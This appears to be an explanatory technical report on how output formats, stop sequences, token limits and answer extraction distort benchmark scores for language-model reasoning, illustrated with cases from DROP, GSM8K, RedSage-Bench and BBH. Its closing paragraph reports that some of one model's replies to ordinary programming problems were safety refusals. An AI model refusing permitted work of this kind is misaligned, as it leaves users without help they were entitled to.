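# How Output Formats and Stop Sequences Distort Tests of Language-Model Reasoning

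## How a model's text becomes a benchmark score

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a procedure for giving them to a model and grading its replies. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between models, and researchers cite them as evidence that a new training method works. Reasoning benchmarks contain questions that take several steps to answer, such as arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics or logic puzzles.

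A model produces text, which the software around it converts into a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) treats the score as the product of that whole pipeline: the prompt template determines the model's input, the limit on output length determines whether a reply can finish, and an extraction rule selects the answer to be graded. A bad setting in any of these can give a correct solution a score of zero.

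### One question and one reply

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Each problem's final answer is a single number, and a reply earns the point if its final number is right.

Here is an invented problem in the same style. Four notebooks cost $2.75 each and a pen costs $1.50; what is the total? Suppose a model replies on four lines:

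```
Let's break this down:
Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00
Total: 11.00 + 1.50 = 12.50
The answer is 12.50
```

The arithmetic is correct. The reply contains three line breaks, and the number that the grader needs comes last, after six others.

### The prompt

The evaluator's software usually adds other text to the question to build the prompt, which is the full text the model receives. Instructions state the task and often the form of the answer, for instance by asking the model to work step by step and finish with the words "The answer is". Many prompts also include a few worked examples in the desired layout before the new question (few-shot prompting). A chat template may then wrap everything in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, in the format the model saw during training.

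For the notebook problem, a prompt might contain eight solved shopping problems, each ending in "The answer is" and a number, followed by the new question. The examples make the model more likely to reply in the format that the grading software expects.

### Generation and its three endings

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

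P(xₙ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

Generation can end when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, a special token that signals that its output is finished. It can also end when the model produces a stop sequence, a string that the evaluator chose in advance for this purpose, or when the reply reaches the token limit, the largest number of tokens that the evaluator allows for one answer. A well-designed evaluation program logs which of these happened, called the stop reason, because a reply that the limit cut off after a complete sentence can look exactly like one that the model had finished.

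Software can score a multiple-choice test without having the model generate any text, by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Hugging Face's 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects. On the same questions, the same model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.6 per cent with the original program, which compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, 63.7 per cent with one that had the model generate a letter, and 48.8 per cent with one that compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The prompts also differed slightly, so no single cause of the low score has been proven.

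Reasoning tests mostly rely on generation because the intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, exist only once the model has written them. In the notebook reply, the second and third lines are the chain of thought and the fourth line gives the answer.

### Extraction, comparison and averaging

After the model generates its text, an answer extractor picks out the answer. The extractor is a rule or sometimes a second model. One simple rule looks for the words "The answer is" and takes the number after them. Another takes the last number in the text. Both return 12.50 for the notebook reply. If the extractor finds nothing gradable, the result is called an unreadable answer, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as wrong or leave it out of the calculation.

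The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. The strings "12.50" and "12.5" are different, so a sensible grader removes currency signs and compares the two as numbers. Free text is much harder to grade, because the same idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of the field. Biderman and several co-authors develop the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. They describe the usual workaround, which is to restrict answers to something a simple rule can check. A single number is ideal for this, but the score then depends on whether the program finds that number in the model's text.

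Averaging comes last. In the simplest case the score is

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ [e(yᵢ) = rᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, yᵢ the text that the model generated for question i, e the extractor and rᵢ the reference answer. The square bracket equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they do not. The chain of thought enters this formula only as material for the extractor. A model can therefore earn the point by luck or by faulty steps, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions to their problems did reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

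When nothing interferes, the notebook reply passes every stage. The model writes its four lines and an end-of-sequence token, the extractor returns 12.50, the comparison with 12.5 succeeds, and the reply adds 1 to the sum.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How a reply ends and how much text surrounds the answer depend on the model's training. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because the institute built several kinds of model on the same foundation and published the evaluation settings for each in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

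A base model has learned mainly to continue text. Given eight solved problems and a ninth question, it will probably write a solution in the same layout and then, quite possibly, continue the pattern with a tenth question. Stop sequences exist largely to end the output before this extra text. When Ettinger and colleagues tried their chat tests on base models, they used a plain template with "Question:" and "Answer:" and added stop sequences to prevent degenerate responses. Their main tests for base models used eight worked examples and a token limit of 512 for GSM8K.

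An instruction-tuned model is further trained on requests and suitable replies, normally inside a chat template. It usually ends its reply with an end-of-sequence token. It also tends to add pleasantries, headings or an opening line such as "Let's break this down:", whether or not the evaluator's extraction rule allows for them.

A reasoning model writes a long block of reasoning, set apart by special markers, before its visible answer. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo developers allowed the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model up to 32,768 tokens per response and the instruction-tuned model of the same size up to 8,192. By comparison, 512 tokens were enough for a base model on GSM8K.

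Ettinger and colleagues let both the instruction-tuned and the reasoning models generate text until they produced the end-of-sequence token or reached the maximum length. They removed any reasoning block before grading, and for question-answering tests they searched the remaining text for the answer with one common set of regular expressions (text search patterns). On small tests, they also took several samples per question and averaged the results. AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so an extraction error on one correct reply lowers the score of a single run by 3.3 percentage points.

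These settings depend on how each kind of model responds. An evaluator who uses a base model's settings on a reasoning model may cut off a long reply and grade only its beginning.

### The five-stage formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as one nested function:

**S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))**

The expression reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions and reference answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the text that the model, m, receives. I is the inference procedure, which runs m on the prompts and returns generated text. E covers extraction and scoring, which turn that text into graded answers. A is the aggregation rule, which combines the grades into the score, S.

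The nesting matters because each function receives only the output of the one inside it. No choice of E can recover the answer if I returns an empty string. But if I returns the full reply and E picks the wrong number from it, a better E can still correct the score later if somebody stored the text.

Berriche and colleagues divide the stages after D into nine settings that an evaluator must choose. The table also shows what each stage does in the notebook example and how many kinds of fault their audit found at that stage.

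| Stage | Settings | In the notebook example | Kinds of fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, dataset | none of the nine | the question and the reference answer 12.5 | 2 |
| P, prompt | prompt template; chat formatting | solved examples, then the question | 3 |
| I, inference | decoding; token limit; stop sequences | the four-line reply | 3 |
| E, extraction and scoring | extraction rule; scoring rule; treatment of unreadable answers | 12.50, which matches | 4 |
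| A, aggregation | aggregation rule | one more correct answer in the mean | 3 |

### The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

The audit behind those counts covered eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, 30,000 of them from RedSage-Bench. The tasks include answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, rating the severity of a software vulnerability, and naming the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues tested 10 models: two proprietary ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialised in cybersecurity.

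For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline twice, once from the documentation and once from the released code, and recorded where the two disagreed. They checked nine settings on each of eight benchmarks, for 72 entries in total. Documentation and code matched on 28 entries, the documentation left 36 unspecified, and the documentation and released material contradicted each other on 8. None of the benchmarks documented its stop sequences. Anyone who wants to repeat such a test has to guess at these settings and may well guess differently from someone else.

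Where they could, the auditors then changed one setting, held the others fixed and measured the change in score. They found 15 failure modes, their term for recurring features of the procedure that can move scores without any change in the model's capability. Of the 120 possible pairs of benchmark and failure mode, 34 occurred, with at least two in every benchmark. Some had very large effects, such as a stop sequence that lowered one model's score by 85.9 percentage points. When all 10 models ran under a common set of rules, nine moved by three or more ranks on at least one benchmark.

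Evaluators can measure these distortions in two ways. Re-scoring means grading stored outputs again under a different extraction or scoring rule. The text stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the new rule. Re-generation means producing new outputs after changing the prompt or a generation setting. It is the only way to study a stop sequence or a token limit, but the outputs may change in more ways than the evaluator intended.

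The audit is better evidence of how faults distort scores than of how often they do. It covers one field, and in four of its eight benchmarks more than 95 per cent of the questions test knowledge more than analysis, so its counts cannot be used to estimate how often mathematics tests go wrong. Berriche and colleagues suggest that mechanical faults in token limits, stop sequences and extraction may carry over to other fields, but they did not test this. They also could not isolate the effect of every fault, and for some they report only the gap between the affected model and the median of the unaffected ones, which may include real differences in ability.

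### Formatting artefacts and reasoning failures

A confound is a second factor that varies with the one under study, so that an observer cannot tell which produced the result. In a reasoning test, the factor under study is whether the model can solve the problem, and one confound is whether it writes the solution in the format the scoring software requires.

Biderman and colleagues report two scores for an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the model scored 72.4 per cent. When the prompt listed the options and the software looked for the letter of the right one, the model scored 26.5 per cent, about what guessing gives with four options. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that the model knew almost no science. After reading some of the model's outputs, Biderman and colleagues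 attributed such near-chance results to a failure to follow the format.

A formatting artefact is a change in score caused by how the evaluator requested, cut off or read the answer, rather than by whether the model could solve the problem. A reasoning failure is an answer that is still wrong when the model is allowed to finish and the extractor reads its answer correctly. If the model had added 11.00 and 1.50 to get 13.50 in the notebook reply, the zero would reflect a reasoning failure. If the extractor instead took 11.00 from the second line of the reply as written, the zero would be a formatting artefact.

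The distinction is harder to draw when the request changes the reasoning itself. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. A prompt that asks only for a number may similarly lower the accuracy of a model that needs to write out intermediate steps. The model fails to find the answer, but it might have found it under a different request. By the definitions above, this failure is still an artefact, but re-scoring cannot correct it because the correct answer was never in the text.

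Readers cannot tell from a published percentage which kind of errors a model made. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, it is difficult to separate format compliance from correctness.

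## Stop sequences that cut off the answer or come too late

A stop sequence is a chosen string of characters that ends a model's reply where it first appears. If it appears before the answer, the extractor receives an unfinished solution. If it appears long after the answer, or never, the extractor receives the answer followed by unrelated text. Both errors have changed scores on public benchmarks by 20 percentage points or more.

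### How the software finds a stop sequence

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has public source code in which each step is visible. Whenever the model produces a token, the program does the following:

1. It converts the token into characters and appends them to the reply.
2. It searches the new text for every string on the evaluator's stop list. The search begins a few characters back, so that it also finds a string whose first half came from an earlier token.
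3. If it finds a match, it deletes the matched string and anything after it, and generation ends. If it finds none, the model produces the next token.

The search compares only characters, so a stop on "." matches the point in 2.75 as well as the full stop at the end of a sentence. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, documents the same behaviour for its stop setting. The reply ends where the string first occurs, and the match is case-sensitive, so a stop on "Question:" misses "question:".

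The evaluator therefore has to guess in advance which characters the model will write only after it has answered. Evaluators take this risk mainly because base models tend to go on to another question. Suppose a base model solves the notebook problem correctly, then invents and solves a new problem about three tickets at $8 each, ending with "The answer is 24". A rule that takes the last number in the text would return 24 for the notebook problem. A stop on "Question:" would have ended the reply just before the invented problem. It would also have saved computing time, since a base model that never produces an end-of-sequence token runs to the token limit on every question.

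### Three stops applied to the notebook reply

The notebook reply from the previous section contains full stops, colons and line breaks, all before the answer. The table shows what remains of the reply under four different stop sequences. A slash marks a line break.

| Stop sequence | Text that survives | Last number in it |
|---|---|---|
| "Question:" | Let's break this down: / Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00 / Total: 11.00 + 1.50 = 12.50 / The answer is 12.50 | 12.50 |
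| full stop | Let's break this down: / Notebooks: 4 × 2 | 2 |
| colon | Let's break this down | none |
| newline | Let's break this down: | none |

The full stop cuts the reply off partway through the price of a notebook, so the extractor returns 2. The colon and the newline both cut it off after the opening phrase, which contains no number, so the answer is unreadable. An extractor that looks for "The answer is" finds no match in any of the three shortened replies.

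Small changes in the model's wording alter the outcome. If the model had left out its opening line, the newline stop would have left "Notebooks: 4 × 2.75 = 11.00", and the extractor would have returned 11.00. That is the total without the pen, so it looks like the model carelessly forgot an item. Unreadable answers attract attention when there are many of them, but somebody who saw only extracted answers like this one would have no reason to suspect the software.

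### The full stop in DROP, 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. In 2023 it added DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a test in which a model reads an English passage and then counts, sorts or calculates with facts from it. The results immediately looked wrong because the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 and, for most models, the DROP score was unrelated to performance on the leaderboard's other tests (Hugging Face, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, 2023).

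Hugging Face and Zeno, a team that builds a tool for exploring model outputs, examined the outputs of five models. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B had scored much lower than expected, and two others had scored well. None of the five correctly answered any question whose reference answer was a decimal number.

The test ended generation at a full stop, and the software treated a decimal point as one. When a model started to write 12.25, its reply was cut off at the decimal point. The extractor received 12, and the scorer marked it wrong regardless of how well the model could do arithmetic.

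Hugging Face used the stored outputs to estimate how many replies were affected. In 10 per cent of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the reply consisted of its correct opening digits, so the model would probably have been right if it had continued. Of the remaining replies, 40 per cent ended in a number that the stop sequence might have interrupted. After also counting replies spoiled by a separate fault in how numbers were handled, Hugging Face concluded that a correct result would require new outputs for more than half of the examples.

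Hugging Face proposed the newline as a better stop. To test this without generating new replies, it cut each stored reply at its first line break and scored the first part again. The new scores agreed well with those on the other tests. Hugging Face called the result an approximation, because re-scoring can shorten a reply that is too long but cannot add digits that the model never generated. A full fix required generating the replies again, and the leaderboard's last complete update had already taken eight years of GPU time (the summed running time of all the processors involved). Since the scoring code also needed revision, Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

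A newline is a suitable stop sequence for DROP because the expected answer is a number, a name or a short phrase on one line, with no chain of thought before it.

### The colon in GSM8K, 2024

The same leaderboard also used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and stopped generation at any of three strings: a colon, "Question:" or "Question". The second and third are sensible because they stop a model that starts inventing another problem. The colon makes both nearly redundant, and it also matches much other text.

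A user's post in Hugging Face's *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* shows the same solution with and without the stop sequence. The problem asks for the average of three typing speeds. In the full version, the model works out the missing speed, 57 words per minute, and writes that it will add all three and divide by 3. After a colon, it calculates the average, 52, and repeats it on the last line after four hash signs.

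The leaderboard's version ended at "divide by 3". The reasoning up to that point was correct, and the model had already stated the right last step. A rule that takes the last number as the answer would return 3, while one that looks for "####", which GSM8K uses to mark the final answer, would return nothing.

Somebody with the username ArkaAbacus later measured the effect. As ArkaAbacus reported in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, had begun one answer with "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs" and lost everything after it to the colon. With the colon off the list and the other two strings still on it, the scores changed as follows:

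| Model | With the colon | Without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% | 5.1 |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% | 21.1 |

Smaug is a further-trained version of the Llama model. It trailed the original by 18 points with the colon in place, which would suggest that the extra training had seriously harmed its arithmetic, but by only 2 points without the colon. Removing the colon cut the Llama model's errors by about a third and Smaug's by about two thirds.

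The leaderboard's maintainers replied that the problem tends to affect more verbose models. Suppose, for example, that each line of a solution has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a colon before the answer. A three-line solution then has an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) of reaching its answer without being cut off, and a ten-line solution has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰). Real lines are not independent, and some models introduce every calculation with a colon, but longer solutions are still more likely to be cut off, even if they are correct.

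The figures come from one person's reruns, and ArkaAbacus had an interest in the result. The proposed fix was in Abacus AI's code repository, and the post described the Smaug run as internal testing. But the truncated outputs leave little doubt about the mechanism, and the maintainers did not dispute it. They explained that the colon came from the LM Evaluation Harness's original GSM8K settings, which its developers had since changed. They said the leaderboard had kept the old version so that all models ran under identical conditions.

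### The newline in RedSage-Bench, 2026

Stopping at a newline, the proposed fix for DROP, caused the largest loss of the three. *RedSage* (Suryanto et al., 2026) introduced RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and 240 open-ended ones. In the text-generation version of the test, the released settings stop the output at the first newline or after 100 tokens, which leaves enough room for a model that answers with a single letter.

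Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, opens its reasoning block and produces a newline before writing any of its answer, so the software ended generation there and passed an empty string to the extractor. Berriche and colleagues recorded 0.0 per cent on each of the benchmark's five tasks. After they fixed the problem, the scores ranged from 81.4 to 90.1 per cent, with a mean of 85.9.

The stop sequence alone may not account for all of this recovery. In a worked example in the appendix, Berriche and colleagues write that the two runs differed only in the stop sequence. But according to their main text and record of settings, they also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and removed the completed reasoning block before extracting the answer. The record also shows that they evaluated the token limit jointly with the stop sequence.

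The newline stop sequence is enough to explain the score of zero, but removing it alone might not have recovered all 85.9 points. With a limit of 100 tokens, many replies would probably still have ended mid-reasoning, without an answer. The 85.9-point gain is best read as the effect of adapting the whole setup to a reasoning model.

A more forgiving extractor does not explain the recovery. On the new replies, Qwen3.6 scored 86.6, 86.6 and 85.9 per cent under the benchmark's three extraction rules, the strictest of which requires an exact match with the reference.

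This stop harmed only one of the ten models in the audit. An evaluator who tried the settings on a few instruction-tuned models would have seen plausible scores and found nothing to correct. The questions in RedSage-Bench mostly test knowledge, but a newline stop would cause the same problem on a mathematics test, where the reasoning block is probably at least as long.

### Replies that run past the answer

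A stop sequence can also come too late. In DROP, the full stop cut some answers short and came too late for others. Whole numbers and names contained no full stop, so models that had picked up the layout of the worked examples left a blank line after the answer and began another passage. Generation ended only at the first full stop in that invented passage.

DROP's main score, called F1, measures word overlap. Precision, p, is the share of words in the reply that also occur in the reference answer. Recall, r, is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the reply. The score combines them:

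F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Take a reference of one word and a reply that contains this word and k other, different words. Then p = 1/(k + 1) and r = 1, which gives

F1 = 2 / (k + 2)

A reply containing only the answer scores 1. Six extra words reduce the score to 0.25, and 18 reduce it to 0.10. A correct answer followed by one long sentence of an invented passage therefore scores almost as low as a wrong answer. Better models came to score lower than weaker ones in this way because they were better at imitating the prompt.

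One of the answers that Hugging Face printed lost even the small remaining credit. The reference answer was 10, and the model wrote 10, a blank line, and then a passage about a census in 2011. The scoring code converts numbers to a standard form, so the reference became "10.0". In the model's reply, the number was followed directly by a line break and the word "Passage", so the code didn't recognise it as a number and left it as "10". Because "10" and "10.0" didn't match, the score was zero.

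#### A model that has not learned to stop

Some models keep generating text after the answer because of their training. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued training a partly trained base model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. In one BBH task, each person in a chain says whether the previous one tells the truth, and the model has to work out whether the last person does.

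Scores fell steeply even on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to name an option. This suggested that lost reasoning ability might not explain the halved score, so Li and colleagues looked at the outputs. For the 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, they counted how many of the outputs that reached the scorer began with the correct answer, and how many of those the scorer accepted.

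Many replies gave the right option and then continued immediately with other text. In about 60 per cent of the cases with extra text, that text began with the marker that opens a new web document in the model's training data. BBH's scorer mostly requires an exact match, so it rejected all these replies.

The cause was a setting in the training code that masked the loss on end-of-sequence tokens. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to make each next token of the training text more probable, and the masking excluded these tokens from that calculation. They were in the right places between documents, so the model received them as input, but it was never trained to produce them. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and otherwise the same settings, but included the end-of-sequence token in the loss, the BBH score rose to 66.44.

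| Model | Begins with the correct answer | Accepted, if it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the further training | 50.39% | 99.82% | 50.30% |
| after it, end-of-sequence token masked | 69.25% | 37.34% | 25.86% |
| after it, end-of-sequence token included | 69.31% | 99.69% | 69.09% |

Apart from rounding, the accuracy in the last column is the product of the two columns before it. Those two columns separate the ability to answer correctly from the ability to stop, which the benchmark score combines. The further training had raised the share of correct answers from about 50 to 69 per cent, but the failure to stop had hidden the gain. Training the model to stop did not change that share, only how often the scorer accepted the answer.

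The measure slightly overcounts correct answers. Li and colleagues print one reply, "(A) and (B)", that begins with the correct answer, (A), even though the model had not chosen between the two. Such cases cannot have been very common, though, because the retrained model reached almost the same share with hardly any surplus text.

Cutting the text at the web-document marker was a possible alternative to retraining. Replies to about 43 per cent of the 5,545 questions were rejected. If the cut had turned 60 per cent of them into correct answers, accuracy would have risen from about 26 to about 52 per cent without any change to the model. By this report's definitions, the low score was a formatting artefact, but the model's fault was real, because anyone using it without a suitable stop sequence would have received the same unwanted text.

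#### Measuring content and stopping separately

Research on code completion offers a more general way to separate the two. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied small models that fill a gap in a program, given the code before and after it. Their main score is exact match, which requires the completion to equal the developer's code, apart from spacing. A model that writes the right line and then adds another scores zero.

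They therefore scored every output twice, once as generated and once after cutting it to the number of lines in the reference answer. If the reference has two lines, the scorer keeps only the first two lines of the output. The second score comes close to what the model would achieve if it always stopped in the right place.

The study compares the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with a version that Erfanian and colleagues trained further on examples ending exactly where the gap ends. Delulu tests whether a model invents functions and variables that do not exist. The other two rows are parts of SAFIM, a larger completion test. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

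| Test | Original, as generated | Original, cut | Tuned, as generated | Tuned, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 42.9 | 48.8 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| SAFIM, control flow | 4.8 | 7.6 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| SAFIM, code blocks (version 2) | 13.4 | 37.6 | 32.9 | 32.9 |

Cutting the output hardly affects the tuned model, which has learned to stop by itself. The effect on the original model depends on the test. On control flow, the tuned model leads by 34.4 points before cutting and 31.7 after, so almost all of its advantage comes from what it writes. On Delulu, the lead shrinks from 18.8 to 13.0 points, so roughly a third of the apparent improvement came from better stopping.

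On the code blocks, the tuned model leads the original by 19.5 points when outputs are scored as generated, but trails it by 4.7 points when the scorer ignores surplus lines. The original model wrote slightly better blocks but kept generating lines after completing them, so the tuned model's lead under the usual score came from learning when to stop.

Perfect stopping could score higher than the second score, which Erfanian and colleagues call an upper bound. On one test of Python completions, cutting lowered the score of another of their models from 47.2 to 39.4 per cent. This is probably because exact match ignores spacing, so an output with an extra blank line counts as correct, but cutting it to the reference's number of lines removes a line it needs.

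The method also needs a reference of the same form as the output. In GSM8K the reference is a single number, which can't be used to judge how many lines of working should come before it. An evaluator of reasoning can still apply the principle by scoring each reply once in full and once up to the point where the model begins a new question.

### A newline that is not a newline

Sometimes an evaluator chooses a reasonable stop and the software searches for a different one. The LM Evaluation Harness reads its settings from files in a format called YAML, in which a newline appears as a backslash followed by the letter n. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that the type of quotation mark matters:

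```
until: ['\n']    # a backslash and the letter n
until: ["\n"]    # a newline
```

In single quotes, YAML reads `\n` as a backslash followed by an n, not as a newline. The program then searches the reply for those two characters, which ordinary prose never contains, so the stop has no effect and a base model keeps generating until it reaches the token limit. No error message appears, because the two characters are a valid stop sequence.

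In mathematics, the same mistake can also cut a solution short. Many models write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose commands begin with a backslash. The command for "not equal", `\neq`, starts with the same two characters as the stop sequence, a backslash and an n. Generation would therefore stop early if a solution began by stating that x ≠ 0, but would run on to the limit if no such command appeared.

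vLLM makes such mistakes easier to find. As an answer in vLLM's *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* explains, each output has a field that contains the string or token that ended it. If a stop never appears in this field over a thousand replies from a base model, or appears in nearly all the replies from a reasoning model, the evaluator should read some of them.

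### Choosing a stop

The safest stop sequences for a base model are the strings that separate the worked examples in the prompt. If each example begins with "Question:" on a new line, a newline followed by "Question:" marks where the model starts to generate another example, and is unlikely to occur inside a solution. The single word "Question", which remained on the GSM8K list after ArkaAbacus removed the colon, is a little riskier because a model may write "Question 1" as a heading for its own working.

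A longer string can also fail to match in more ways. If the model writes "Problem:" instead, or puts a space before the word, the software finds no match and the reply runs on. This is usually less harmful than cutting the reply off too early, because the answer is still in the text.

A single punctuation mark or newline is a suitable stop sequence only if the expected answer cannot contain it and the model writes nothing before the answer. In DROP, the newline met this condition but the full stop did not. None of the three marks in the notebook example meets it in a test that invites a chain of thought. Programs that ask a model for one line of reasoning at a time also stop at a newline, but they do so intentionally.

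Reasoning models need a further precaution because vLLM searches the whole output for stop sequences, including the reasoning block. Its minimum-length setting exempts the first tokens of a reply from the search, but this is unreliable here because nobody knows in advance how long the reasoning will be. Berriche and colleagues built their own evaluation program to generate without any stop sequence, remove the reasoning block, and then apply a stop to the rest if the test calls for one. The LM Evaluation Harness has had an option to remove reasoning blocks since July 2025, according to its project page. Removing the block does not help if a stop has already ended generation inside it, so the evaluator has to deal with the stop list as well.

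The same approach works for any model. The evaluator lets it generate text until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the token limit, stores the complete output, and cuts the text afterwards. If the first cut turns out to be wrong, re-scoring with another takes seconds. If a stop sequence ends generation too early, re-scoring can't recover the missing text, as Hugging Face found with the decimals missing from DROP answers.

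Generating without stop sequences and trimming the text afterward takes more computing time. The increase is small for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which normally end their own replies. A base model may fill the whole token limit on every question, so the extra time becomes large across thousands of questions and many models. A reasonable compromise is to stop base models during generation at the separator used in the prompt and make all finer cuts in the stored text.

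## Token limits and unfinished reasoning

Without stop sequences, a token limit can still cut off a reply, even in the middle of a number. If the limit ended the notebook reply after "Total: 11.00 + 1.50", a rule that takes the last number would return 1.50, and a rule that searches for "The answer is" would find nothing.

The model normally cannot shorten its work to fit the token limit, because it has no information about the limit. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues explain in *GVS5H* (2026), a study of models on programming problems, that the server enforces the limit and the prompt does not include it. Up to the cutoff, the model writes what it would have written under a higher limit. Anthropic offers a separate setting that shows the model a budget, but the evaluator has to switch it on.

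### A sweep from 8 to 4,096 tokens

Verma measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Verma varied only the token limit and kept the prompts, greedy decoding and extraction rule the same.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
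| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 8 tokens, the model got one question right. Most of the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens, where most solutions reached their last line.

A cut-off reply does not always score zero. If c is the share of replies that the limit cut off, a the accuracy of the finished replies and b the accuracy of the others, then

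score = (1 − c) × a + c × b

At 256 tokens, the cut-off share c was 0.592. Even if every finished reply was right, finished replies supplied at most 40.8 of the 51.55 points. At least 10.75 points therefore came from cut-off replies, which means at least 18 per cent of those replies were scored as correct (0.1075 / 0.592). Some had probably already stated the answer and were adding a remark, and others may have broken off at a number that happened to match. A high cut-off share is therefore a sign that a score is unreliable, but it doesn't show how far off the score is. To measure the error, the evaluator has to generate the replies again under a higher limit. Verma did this for 512 of the questions, and moving from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones.

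Raising the token limit above 1,024 barely changed accuracy. In a second sweep, accuracy was 93.25 per cent at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18 per cent at 4,096. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed between 1,024 and 4,096, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. In the first sweep, only about three replies had reached the 1,024-token limit, so the higher limit probably did not cause all seven changes. Batching may have caused some of them, since Verma found elsewhere that even greedy decoding can produce different text when the software processes requests in different batches.

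### When the reasoning uses the whole allowance

Qwen3-8B can also run as a reasoning model. With its thinking mode on, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every reply during the reasoning, before any answer text. Accuracy was 8.4 per cent, presumably because the extractor found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

The same model scored 51.55 per cent at that limit with thinking off. The limit covers the reasoning block and the visible answer together, and the answer comes last, so a reasoning model that runs short of tokens loses its answer first. The 43-point gap between the two scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how thinking affects arithmetic ability. Verma advises evaluators to count reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, where the output format allows it, because a single total does not show why an answer is missing.

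### A limit below the provider's minimum

In one case a low limit prevented the model from running at all. SecEval, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, allowed five tokens per answer, enough for a letter or two. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that rejects any request with a limit under 16 tokens, so every request returned an error message. The benchmark's software treated these messages as answers and searched them for letters, and enough letters matched to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3 per cent. With the limit at 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent.

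The fault affected one of the ten models in the audit. A log of stop reasons would have exposed it immediately, because a request the provider rejects has no stop reason.

### Limit hits on hard programming problems

A token limit that seems high can still be too low for some models. Gao and colleagues ran six models five times on each of the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with reasoning on and a limit of 128,000 tokens. They counted how often each model reached the limit. The table covers the runs in which a model had a single call to solve each problem, and it gives rounded average lengths.

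| Model | Average tokens per problem | Replies at the limit, of 500 | Replies without code | Score | Score on replies with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3,300 | 0 | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12,000 | 3 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29,000 | 11 | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 58,000 | 51 | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
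| Qwen3.8-27B | 74,000 | 150 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |

The same limit was more than 40 times the average length for one model and less than twice the average for another. The limit did not cause every missing program, since six of Fable 5's nine replies without code were safety refusals.

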